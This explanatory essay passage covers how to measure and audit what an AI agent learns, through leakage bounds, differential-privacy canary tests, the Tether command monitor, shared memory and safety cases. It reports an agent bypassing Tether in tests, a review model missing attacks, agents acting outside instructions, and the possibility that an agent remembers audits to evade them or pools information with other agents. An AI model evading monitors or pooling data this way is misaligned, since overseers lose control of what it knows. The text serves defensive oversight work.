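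Most replies fall short of the limit for most purposes, but Alvim and colleagues prove that for any prior that rules no secret out, some gain function reaches it. Their example is a cancer test for a disease that one patient in 125 has. The test is positive for 90% of patients who have the disease and 7% of those who don't. Even after a positive result the patient is probably healthy, so the best guess is "no cancer" either way, and the test doesn't help someone who only wants to guess right. But if finding a cancer is worth 124 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy patient, the test raises the expected gain by a factor of 1.83, which is the limit for this test. An operator could similarly misjudge a reply to an agent as harmless because it wouldn't change the agent's best guess.

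### The limit ignores the stake

Leakage multiplies an attacker's chance of success, so its effect depends on how large that chance was beforehand. Alvim and colleagues consider 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords, and a program that reveals one randomly chosen user's password. The leakage is 10 bits whether the attacker needs all 1,000 passwords or any one of them. The chance of getting all of them rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible, while the chance of getting one rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

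Suppose the company puts two equally profitable contracts out to tender, and a supplier's AI agent may bid for only one. Its single rival has already submitted a sealed bid that the agent can't beat, and this bid is equally likely to be for either contract. The agent wins if it picks the other contract, so without information it has an even chance. Learning which contract the rival chose takes only one bit and makes winning certain.

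| Profit from the contract | Expected profit without the bit | With the bit | Factor | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | 2 | $500 |
| $100 million | $50 million | $100 million | 2 | $50 million |

The maximal leakage is 1 bit in both rows, and a read meter would record the same amount. Alvim and colleagues prove that, in general, multiplying every gain by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged. They suggest also looking at the difference, which they call additive leakage and which can represent the money an attacker expects to make. The difference can mislead too, because a rise from one in a million to about 30% is much more significant than a rise from 40% to 70%, although both add about 30 percentage points. As a rough guide, they advise treating a leak as significant only if the ratio and the difference are both large.

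In most tenders, a bit would be worth less than this. Suppose the agent can do the work for $800,000, and the rival has bid either $900,000 or $1 million with equal probability. Bidding just under $900,000 always wins and earns about $100,000. Bidding just under $1 million earns about $200,000 but wins only half the time, so it also averages about $100,000. An agent that knows the rival's bid earns about $150,000 on average, so the bit is worth about $50,000 and multiplies the agent's average profit by about 1.5.

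In one kind of task, earnings do rise in proportion to bits. Some prediction markets use a logarithmic rule, which pays a forecaster b log₂ r plus a constant, where r is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Each bit of mutual information then earns b on average. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a LessWrong post, accordingly describes b as the price of a bit. But the organiser chooses b, and a market with b = $1 million pays 10,000 times as much for the same bit as one with b = $100. So even here, where bits measure usefulness exactly, the operator has to know b to tell how much a bit is worth.

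### When a wrong move is costly

The factor of 2ᴸ also depends on no gain being negative, but many actions can lose money, set off an alarm or lock an account. *Quantitative approaches to information protection*, a set of lecture slides from 2014, shows how much this matters by comparing the all-or-nothing tool with one that always returns all but the last three bits of the key. Both tools have a maximal leakage of 61 bits, and both give the assistant a one-in-eight chance of guessing the key in one try.

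If the assistant may try eight keys, the trimmed key is worse for the company, because one of the eight is sure to work. With the all-or-nothing tool, the assistant still gets in only about one time in eight. But if a wrong key triggers an alarm, the all-or-nothing tool is worse for the company. Suppose the right key is worth 1 to the assistant, a wrong one −1, and no attempt 0. With the trimmed key, an attempt is worth 1/8 − 7/8 = −3/4 on average, so the assistant does better by not trying. With the all-or-nothing tool, it knows when it has the real key, tries only then, and gains 1/8 on average. Without either tool it would gain nothing, so the improvement can't be expressed as a finite multiple.

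When a wrong choice loses money, one bit can also multiply an agent's expected gain by far more than 2. Suppose that winning one of the two contracts brings the supplier's agent $500,000 after costs, while losing wastes $400,000 of preparation. With an even chance of winning, a bid is worth $50,000 on average, and the bit raises that tenfold to $500,000. If losing wasted more than $500,000, the agent wouldn't bid without the bit. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) notes that a ratio seems meaningless when one gain is positive and the other negative, and excludes gain functions that can make the expected gain negative.

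The difference still has a limit in such cases. Let R be the distance between the worst outcome and the best. Adding the same amount to every gain doesn't change the difference, so the operator can shift the scale to run from 0 to R. The gain after the reply is then at most R, and the gain before it is at least 2⁻ᴸ times the gain after. It follows that

increase in expected gain ≤ R × (1 − 2⁻ᴸ).

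Issa and colleagues give this argument for the chance of a correct guess, where R is 1. In the bidding example, R is $900,000 and L is 1, so the increase can't exceed $450,000, which is exactly what the agent gains.

Under this formula, one bit can be worth half the range, 3 bits 87.5% of it, and 10 bits 99.9%. To keep the increase below $1,000 when $100 million is at stake, the operator would have to limit maximal leakage to about 0.000014 bits, which in practice means giving no answer or one that is almost pure noise. Caps of several bits protect secrets that are hard to guess, such as keys and passwords, but they offer very little protection when the agent is choosing between a few options and the stakes are high.

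### What the agent already knows

The factor also multiplies the agent's original chance of success, which, as Issa and colleagues point out, a system's designer cannot control. Ten bits about a random 64-bit key give the assistant at best a one in 18 quadrillion chance of guessing it. But if the assistant has found an old backup that lists 1,000 candidate keys, 10 bits are enough to identify the right one.

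Side information, meaning what the observer knows from elsewhere, can also give meaning to a message that has none by itself, as with the masked payroll table. The email with the random numbers has zero maximal leakage about Ana's band on its own, but it reveals the band to an assistant that already holds the table. Issa and colleagues therefore define conditional maximal leakage, which takes the observer's side information Z into account:

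log₂ max over z of Σ_y maxₓ P(y|x, z),

where x runs over the secrets that are still possible given z. Once Ana's masked value is fixed, each of her 16 possible bands would require a different random number. The sum is therefore 16, and the conditional leakage is 4 bits.

They also prove that the separate leakages of two observations can be added if, once the secret is fixed, knowing one observation doesn't help predict the other. Two counts with fresh noise added to each meet this condition. The masked table and its random numbers don't, because the table was masked with those numbers, and adding their separate leakages would give 0 bits instead of the correct 4.

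The read meter in L3M covers this case only if it was running when the masked table entered. If the table was in the model's training data, for example, the email would carry the mailbox label, so the payroll total would stay at zero even though the email completed the payroll table.

Ordinary office messages can have the same effect. Suppose the company always inspects the lowest bidder's factory before it signs a contract, and the assistant knows this. An email that books a taxi to one supplier's factory then reveals who bid lowest. Taint tracking would miss the connection because an employee who knew the result booked the taxi, and no software copied anything from the bids into the email. To measure the leak, an operator would need to know the company's habit and that the assistant knew it.

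Issa and colleagues prove that conditional leakage never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible messages, whatever the observer already knows. A one-bit message can therefore leak at most one bit of a secret. An operator who caps the total information an agent receives can rely on this limit without knowing what the agent already knows. A cap on payroll data alone doesn't cover information from other sources, such as the taxi email.

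Alvim and colleagues prove a similar result about correlations. If a tool reads only the payroll table, what it reveals about anything else, such as who is about to resign, can't exceed the tool's own capacity, however the two are linked. A cap of 20 bits on the payroll tool therefore also covers links that nobody has found yet. Their example is a person's favourite dish, which may be harmless to reveal today but sensitive once researchers connect it to a disease. The cap still has the same problem with stakes as any other cap.

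### Information that takes work to use

All the measures so far assume an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, an encrypted payroll file is as informative as the original, provided the encrypted text determines the contents. Xu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) that encrypted messages have high mutual information with the plans they conceal, even though the people who intercept them can't read them.

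They propose to measure what a particular kind of reader can predict. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Each method f turns an observation y into a probability f[y](x) for every possible secret x. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is

H_V(X|Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[y](x) that any f in V achieves.

H_V(X) is the same quantity for a reader who has no observation. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

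I_V(Y→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y).

If V contains every possible method, the usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only methods that can't break the encryption, the encrypted payroll file has close to zero usable bits.

Usable information can differ from mutual information. Suppose two files each contain one random bit, and Ana is in the top half of the pay scale exactly when the bits differ. The reader uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each input a weight and adds up the results. No choice of weights helps, because neither bit alone is informative about Ana's pay, so the best forecast remains 50% and the usable information is zero. If a program first compares the bits and passes on "same" or "different", the reader gains 1 bit of usable information. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

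So the data-processing inequality, which made bit counts attractive, fails for usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, explains that processing doesn't create new information but makes existing information easier to use. The slides from 2014 give an example with a large secret prime number p. One program outputs p², and another outputs pq, where q is a second random prime. In the information-theoretic sense, both leak p completely. But p is easy to recover from p² by taking the square root, while factoring pq is believed to be infeasible for large primes.

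A meter that counts only usable bits, and so counts nothing for encrypted files, would be dangerous because what is usable can change after a file has entered. If the assistant stores the encrypted payroll file on Monday and finds its 128-bit key on Friday, the key alone makes 4,000 bits about pay usable. A later model might also have methods that the current one lacks. *Data Checklist* describes a conditional version of V-information, from 2021, that leaves out what the reader could already predict from other data. This is close to what an operator wants to know, but the operator would have to list every prediction method the agent can carry out, and a list that is too short makes the count too low. A meter that counts encrypted files in full will often count too much, but it avoids this error.

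#### Proofs, algorithms and practice

A result that follows from what an agent already has adds zero Shannon information, but it can still be useful. A mathematical proof follows from the axioms, and the prime factors of a public encryption key follow from the key. An agent given those factors could read every message encrypted with that key.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and a training method, and no human games. Both the rules and the method are short to describe, so by Shannon's measure it learned next to nothing. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which counts the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They look for the model that, within the computing limit,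 gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Epiplexity is the length of the model's part of that description. It can be roughly estimated from a training run as the area between the curve of the model's prediction error and the curve's final level.

How much a model can learn from data also depends on what other information it has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a program that simulates market crises. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated prices if it has to discover the patterns in them, but there can be far less left to learn from those prices if it also receives the simulator's code.

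Epiplexity might help a developer judge which data would make a model more capable in general, but it would be a poor basis for limiting what an agent can do with a secret. Finzi and colleagues state that it doesn't measure whether the structure in data is relevant to a particular task, and they list randomly generated API keys among the data with almost nothing to learn. The PocketOS token was such a string and would have scored close to zero, but it gave the coding agent the power to delete a company's database.

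A cap on raw size does limit how much a proof or algorithm can help an agent with limited computing power, because the agent could instead pick a reply at random, which takes hardly any computation. If a stronger model may send the assistant only 10 bits of advice, the assistant's chance of solving a problem can rise by a factor of at most 1,024, however much computation went into the advice. But useful proofs and programs are long, and a cap that admits one page of text, about 3,000 bytes, allows a factor of 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to limit anything in practice.

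### Can a superintelligence manage with almost no information?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that withholding information would be an unreliable check on a superintelligence. In Luuk's summary, such a system could work out a great deal from little evidence, or even by reasoning alone.

This objection fails against a correct limit on a channel. The formula for the gain after a reply already assumes the observer takes the best possible action for every reply, so the factor of 2ᴸ holds even for a perfect reasoner. If the payroll tool releases one bit about Ana and the assistant has no other way to learn about her pay, the assistant can at most double its chance of naming her pay band, however intelligent it is.

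The objection applies much more strongly to everything outside the channel. A more intelligent agent can learn more from its training data, notice that a reply took longer than usual, or recognise what the taxi email means. It may also learn more from data that people consider meagre. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out one person among 8 billion. A single mailbox search might return 5,000 words of email, which is about 240,000 bits, or 60 times as much as all the pay bands. Today's model may leave most of that unused. An operator who bases a limit on how little the current model infers would have to reset it for the next one, while a limit based on size would stay valid.

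An agent can work out some things without any evidence, such as mathematical proofs and, as AlphaZero did, strategies for games with known rules. But if the payment key is random, an agent without evidence has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of guessing it, however well it reasons.

Luuk replies that a prediction about the physical world becomes knowledge only when observation confirms it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception, but adds that finding proofs takes time and that a theorem gives no physical control until somebody builds something with it. Luuk also argues that even if reasoning alone did produce the knowledge, limits on what the agent may do would still restrict the agent.

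Luuk also asks why Archimedes didn't discover relativity, and answers that he lacked what later generations had accumulated, such as algebraic notation, calculus, planetary observations and the experiments on the speed of light that preceded Einstein's theory. Archimedes could not have reasoned his way to the observations and experimental results, but notation and calculus are products of thought, and a fast enough reasoner might have worked them out. A present-day agent is in a much better position than Archimedes because it also starts with a large share of what people have written down since his time.

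A more practical weakness in Luuk's reply is that an agent can profit without confirmed knowledge. In the tender where winning brings $500,000 and losing costs $400,000, an agent that is 90% sure which contract its rival chose can expect $410,000. Certainty would add only $90,000. Similarly, someone who bet on the Higgs boson in 1964 would have won without running an experiment. Luuk's argument is therefore weaker where the agent can act on good odds than where a wrong hypothesis is expensive, as in building a new machine.

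An operator can at least meter an agent's experiments, because the agent has to see the result to test a guess. If the purchasing assistant offers a supplier a low price to find out how desperate the supplier is, the answer arrives as an email, and a read meter can count it like any other.

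## Whether an outsider could check the limits

A read meter can count every email the purchasing assistant receives, but the company runs the meter itself. A regulator, or a supplier that has submitted a sealed bid, may want someone independent to confirm how much the assistant has learned about the bid. An auditor would need to check four things.

| What to check | Evidence the auditor can get | What the auditor still has to trust |
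|---|---|---|
| Data has the right label where it enters | Random samples of files and tool results, fake records planted in the payroll table | The data outside the samples |
| The meter covers every input | The list of tools, the network settings, attempts to bring data in by another route | The operating system and the sandbox, the closed environment the agent runs in |
| The totals are correct | Proofs about the software, a recalculation from the log, tests with planted records | That the company runs the same software it showed the auditor |
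| The agent can't alter the log | The log's permissions, copies that the auditor holds | The software that writes each entry |

Sampling catches common labelling mistakes but not rare ones. If the auditor opens 300 random files labelled public and finds no payroll data, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the files with that label contain any. If there are 10,000 such files, almost 100 could still be mislabelled, and a single one could hold the whole payroll table. The auditor can also add a fictional employee with an unusual name to the table, much as Yuan and colleagues planted account codes to test ADLER. Searching for that name in every context that lacks the payroll label finds copied rows but not summaries.

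It is harder to check that a meter covers everything an agent learns, because the meter can't count data that bypasses it. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two between late August and mid-October 2026. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent will keep to the metered route, and can rely on the meter only where other software blocks every other route.

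A component outside the model must keep the log. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, point out that a language model receives trusted instructions and outside text as one stream of tokens, so an attacker can imitate any marker of trust that appears in the text. They argue that no amount of training can guarantee that the model will tell trusted instructions from outside text. Their remedy is a tag that records where each piece of text came from, which a component outside the model attaches and verifies.

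The company could alter the log too. To guard against this, the logging software can include in each entry a hash of the previous one, and the company can send the latest hash to the auditor every night. If somebody later changes Tuesday's entries, the hashes will no longer match the one the auditor received. The auditor still can't tell from the hashes whether the entries were correct or complete when the software wrote them.

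### What Tether proves and what it assumes

Labels are especially hard to track when an agent can run any command on a computer. One command may start a script that opens dozens of files, and you can't tell which from the command's text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that solves this by giving each command a trial run. The monitor puts a temporary layer over the file system, holds the command's network traffic at a checkpoint, and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening or writing a file. It translates these requests into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows the actions, the monitor makes the command's changes permanent. Otherwise it discards the changes.

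Let T be the label of the agent's context and σ(r) the label of file r. When the agent reads r,

T becomes T ⊔ σ(r).

A file's location and size have their own labels, so listing a folder can also raise T. If the agent copies the payroll file to notes.txt without looking at it, T stays the same and notes.txt gets the payroll label. T rises if the agent opens notes.txt later.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, the language that L3M also uses, and proved seven properties of it. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context. That is the kind of claim a company would need to make about payroll. Tether's confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and the core of the argument has four steps:

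1. When the run begins, T is at most Sensitive.
2. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise T, and the policy allows these only if the data's label is at most Sensitive.
3. The join of two labels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive, so T stays within the limit after every allowed action. A blocked action changes no labels.
4. By induction, T stays within the limit however many actions the agent takes.

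The team also proved that Secret data can't reach the context through a chain of copies. A language model helped write the proofs, but an auditor doesn't have to trust the model, because Lean checks every step and the auditor can rerun the check.

The proofs cover lists of simple actions. They take the starting labels as given, as LLMbda's proof does, and don't show that Tether translates real commands correctly, so the auditor has to trust the translation software, the core of the operating system, the file-system layer and the network checkpoint. The team tested the translation by generating chains of file operations, carrying them out in many ways and comparing the resulting labels with the correct ones. They also had an AI agent try to bypass the monitor in ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team fixed gaps, such as one involving hard links, which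 give the same file a second name. A second model threw out any action that Tether isn't designed to track, so the 0% doesn't cover those actions.

The untracked actions include database queries and programs that keep running in the background. A strict policy can block them, but Tether can't track labels through them. This would matter to the company, since payroll tables are usually stored in databases. Tether also doesn't guarantee noninterference, because it monitors only one run at a time, so the agent can still learn something about the payroll file from a block.

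Among recorded coding-agent runs that it could track fully, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. The policy might do worse on new tasks because the team refined it by trying drafts on benchmark runs. Seventeen of the 74 false alarms came from reads of sensitive files, for instance when a search opened every file on the disk and Tether counted them all as seen by the agent. For an inventory of what an agent holds, overcounting in this way is safer than undercounting.

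Sistla and colleagues also tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. Even with Tether's policy in its instructions, Auto Mode missed 10.8% of the attacks, and it could reach different verdicts on the same run. An auditor can reproduce Tether's decisions from the policy and the recorded actions, but can't reproduce Auto Mode's that way.

Tether's labels don't show amounts, so the auditor would still need a read meter like the one designed for L3M.

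### Testing ε with planted records

A proof that the payroll tool is private at ε = 1 puts an upper limit on what the tool can leak, provided the code does what the proof assumes, but code often doesn't. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 violations of their privacy guarantees.

An auditor can also approach ε from below. They plant a record, often called a canary, and try to tell from the tool's answers whether it is there. This is a membership test. Let TPR be the share of runs with the record in which the auditor says "present", and FPR the share of runs without it in which they wrongly say the same. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and rearranging gives

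ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives a matching formula for the answer "absent". It also replaces each rate with the cautious end of its confidence interval, so luck alone is unlikely to produce a high result.

Suppose the auditor tests a copy of the payroll tool on invented data, which uses none of the real privacy budget. The tool answers a single count at a claimed ε of 1. A fictional employee is in the top four pay bands in 1,000 runs and in a lower band in another 1,000. The auditor guesses "top four" in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. The formula gives an estimate of ln 3, or about 1.10, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is only about 0.93, so the test doesn't disprove the claim. The same rates in 10,000 runs of each kind would give a lower bound of 1.04, which would disprove it.

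Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A better attack might have found more, and the number of runs limits what any attack can show. Even an auditor who guessed right every time in 1,000 runs of each kind could conclude only that ε is at least about 5.6. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) found a large gap between the proved and the measured ε, especially where the proved ε was large. It gives three reasons: the attacks used only the final output, the proved limit may be higher than the true ε, and the auditing method loses precision at high values.

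Repeated runs are cheap for a tool that returns a count, but not for a model that takes weeks to train. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes how auditors first retrained a model many times, and later learned to get enough evidence from a single run by planting many independent records. The calculation behind one such test appears in *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which presents a toolkit for these audits. If a coin toss decides whether each record goes in, and δ is 0, the number of correct guesses can be no higher than if each had a chance of

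e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

of being right. At ε = 1 this is 73%. An auditor who guessed 85 out of 100 records correctly could reject a claim of ε = 1, because the chance of doing so well would be under 1%. The auditor may also skip doubtful records, which can strengthen the result unless too few guesses remain.

The choice of record matters too. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses realistic synthetic records because it considers them a more plausible attack than text with word pairs that never occur in real data. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) notes that auditors can run the same tests on systems with no proved ε. They can then measure leakage but have no upper limit to compare it with.

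An auditor who can see inside the program can find mistakes more directly, using a tool from Cebere and colleagues. The tool runs the program on one dataset and records the output of each step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and substitutes the recorded outputs. Everything that depends only on those outputs should be identical in both runs, so any difference shows that private data has leaked into a part of the program that shouldn't use it. The tool also checks whether the input to each noisy step changed by more than the sensitivity the programmer declared. If some employees appear twice in the payroll table, for example, one person can change a count by 2. A programmer who declared a sensitivity of 1 would have added half the noise needed, and each query would use twice the stated ε.

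The auditor still has to know that the company runs the program they inspected. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it lets the company show, without revealing the data, that it carried out a particular calculation. But Cebere and colleagues point out that such a proof shows only that the program matches its description. If the description contains the mistake about sensitivity, a program with the same mistake will still pass.

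### Memory, resets and copies

An agent that keeps notes starts each week with what it learned before, so its account needs an opening balance. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes four rules for episodic memory, an agent's record of particular events it took part in:

- People can interpret the memories.
- Users can add and delete them.
- The memories are separate from the rest of the system, so that users can detach them.
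- The agent can't edit them.

Under these proposals, an auditor could read the stored memories, compare them with the log and confirm that a reset had removed them. DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users change memories and keeping them accurate. But a deletion also removes evidence an auditor could use, so the company could keep a log, outside the agent's reach, of the labels and amounts it deleted.

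Memory could also make the audit less reliable. An agent that remembers past audits might learn when they happen and what they contain, and so evade them. But DeChant thinks memories are easier to withhold from an agent than most information. If a developer removes a public fact from a model, an agent with internet access can look it up, but the agent's own history isn't published anywhere.

A reset lowers the opening balance only if it is complete, and deleting every summary and file may not be enough. If the company has trained the model on its old conversations, the information may also be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. DeChant notes that methods for removing it from the weights are still unreliable, so in that case the auditor should carry the old total forward.

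If the company copies an assistant that holds 3 bits about the bids, each copy starts with a balance of 3 bits, but the two together still hold only 3 because the information is the same. They may read different things afterwards, so the auditor has to add up what each one reads from then on.

Separate limits for each agent protect very little when agents can pool what they learn. Suppose there are three sealed bids, each a whole number of dollars up to about 1.05 million, or 60 bits in total. Fifteen assistants with a limit of 4 bits each could divide up the questions and learn all three bids exactly. Ten assistants, each with a privacy budget of ε = 1 for payroll data, could together reach ε = 10, which is enough to be almost certain of Ana's pay band. A single limit has to cover all the agents that can exchange messages or open the same files.

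Agents can pool information without anyone intending it. Bhattarai and Vu describe a research group's agent that writes one scientist's preferred methods into a shared playbook. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals unpublished work. Lahjouji and Colaco's survey found that information flow control was the only mechanism to address both leaks across sessions and leaks from combining harmless pieces of information. It also found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy, so an auditor has no standard test. Tether doesn't yet cover agents that start other agents.

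### Safety cases and outside evaluators

A developer could use such an account as evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a "knowledge-limited" type of claim, such as "System X cannot retrieve or deduce information outside the approved knowledge base." A meter can support the claim that a system cannot retrieve this information, but the claim that it cannot deduce it is much harder to defend, since the agent described earlier identified Hacker News users from public data.

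Lee and colleagues count the knowledge-limited claim as intrinsic, meaning that it rests on properties of the model itself. They call claims that rest on outside controls "access-limited", such as "System X cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints." A read limit is an outside control, so the developer should make a claim about access. For the purchasing assistant, the claim might be that no payroll data entered the context this week except through a tool with a total ε of 1. That is narrower than "the assistant doesn't know anyone's pay", but the developer can produce evidence for it.

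The evidence would also fill a gap, since at most 10% of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed link a safety claim to monitoring after release. A log of what the agent reads is one form of this monitoring. It stays relevant when a supplier changes the underlying model, while older test results can become obsolete.

Most outsiders will never see such a log, because it describes private data and internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the same reason for letting evaluators see what the company can't publish. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Under the terms Сизов reports, six METR researchers have company laptops and can use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance,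 such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

An evaluator with this much access could complete the whole checklist, including the tests with planted records, and publish the totals but not the log. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. A short account in a fixed format for each agent or group of agents would be a reasonable candidate for a standard.

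### A statement for the purchasing assistant

For one week of the purchasing assistant's work, the account might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | One assistant, with its context, memory and files; no copies or helper agents |
| Period | Monday 9:00 to Friday 17:00 |
| Opening balance | Zero for all three sources; the company erased the memory and everything derived from it on Sunday |
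| Payroll | Ten noisy counts at ε = 0.1 each; total ε = 1, δ = 0, for a change to one employee's pay band |
| Sealed bids | Four yes-or-no answers; at most 4 bits |
| Mail | 200,000 bytes read; at most 1.6 million bits |
| Not counted | The model's training data, web pages, reply times |
| Auditor's checks | 300 files sampled for labels; payroll tool tested with planted records; totals recalculated from the log |
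| Taken on trust | The operating system, the sandbox, and the labels of files outside the sample |

The auditor can conclude from the payroll entry that the tool's answers changed the odds between any two pay bands for Ana by a factor of at most 2.72, if her pay is independent of other people's. The auditor can't rule out that the assistant knows her pay, because someone may have mentioned it in an email. The assistant read 200,000 bytes of mail, and all 1,000 pay bands would fit into 500 bytes.

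The bids entry means that the four answers multiplied the assistant's chance of guessing anything about the bids by at most 16. The assistant could still have gained a lot, because two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the lowest of three bidders, which leaves two answers for learning something else. Under the earlier formula for decisions that can lose money, 4 bits can be worth up to 94% of the difference between the worst outcome and the best.

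The mail entry shows only a size, which corresponds to about 33,000 words, so the auditor can't tell whether they were newsletters or contracts. A password takes up a few dozen bytes and could matter more than all the rest.

If the three figures were added into one score, mail would make up 99.9% of it. At ε = 1, the payroll answers can leak at most 1,296 bits about the whole table, so the total would be about 1,601,300 bits. If the company doubled the assistant's allowance for bids, the score would rise by 0.00025%. If the assistant skipped a single newsletter of 2,000 bytes, the score would fall by 16,000 bits, more than if the company had cut off payroll and bids altogether.

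Weighting the figures would solve this only if the auditor knew what each bit was worth to the assistant. In the earlier tender example, one bit was worth either $500 or $50 million. An auditor who wants to know whether the assistant learned more this week than last should compare payroll with payroll, bids with bids and mail with mail.
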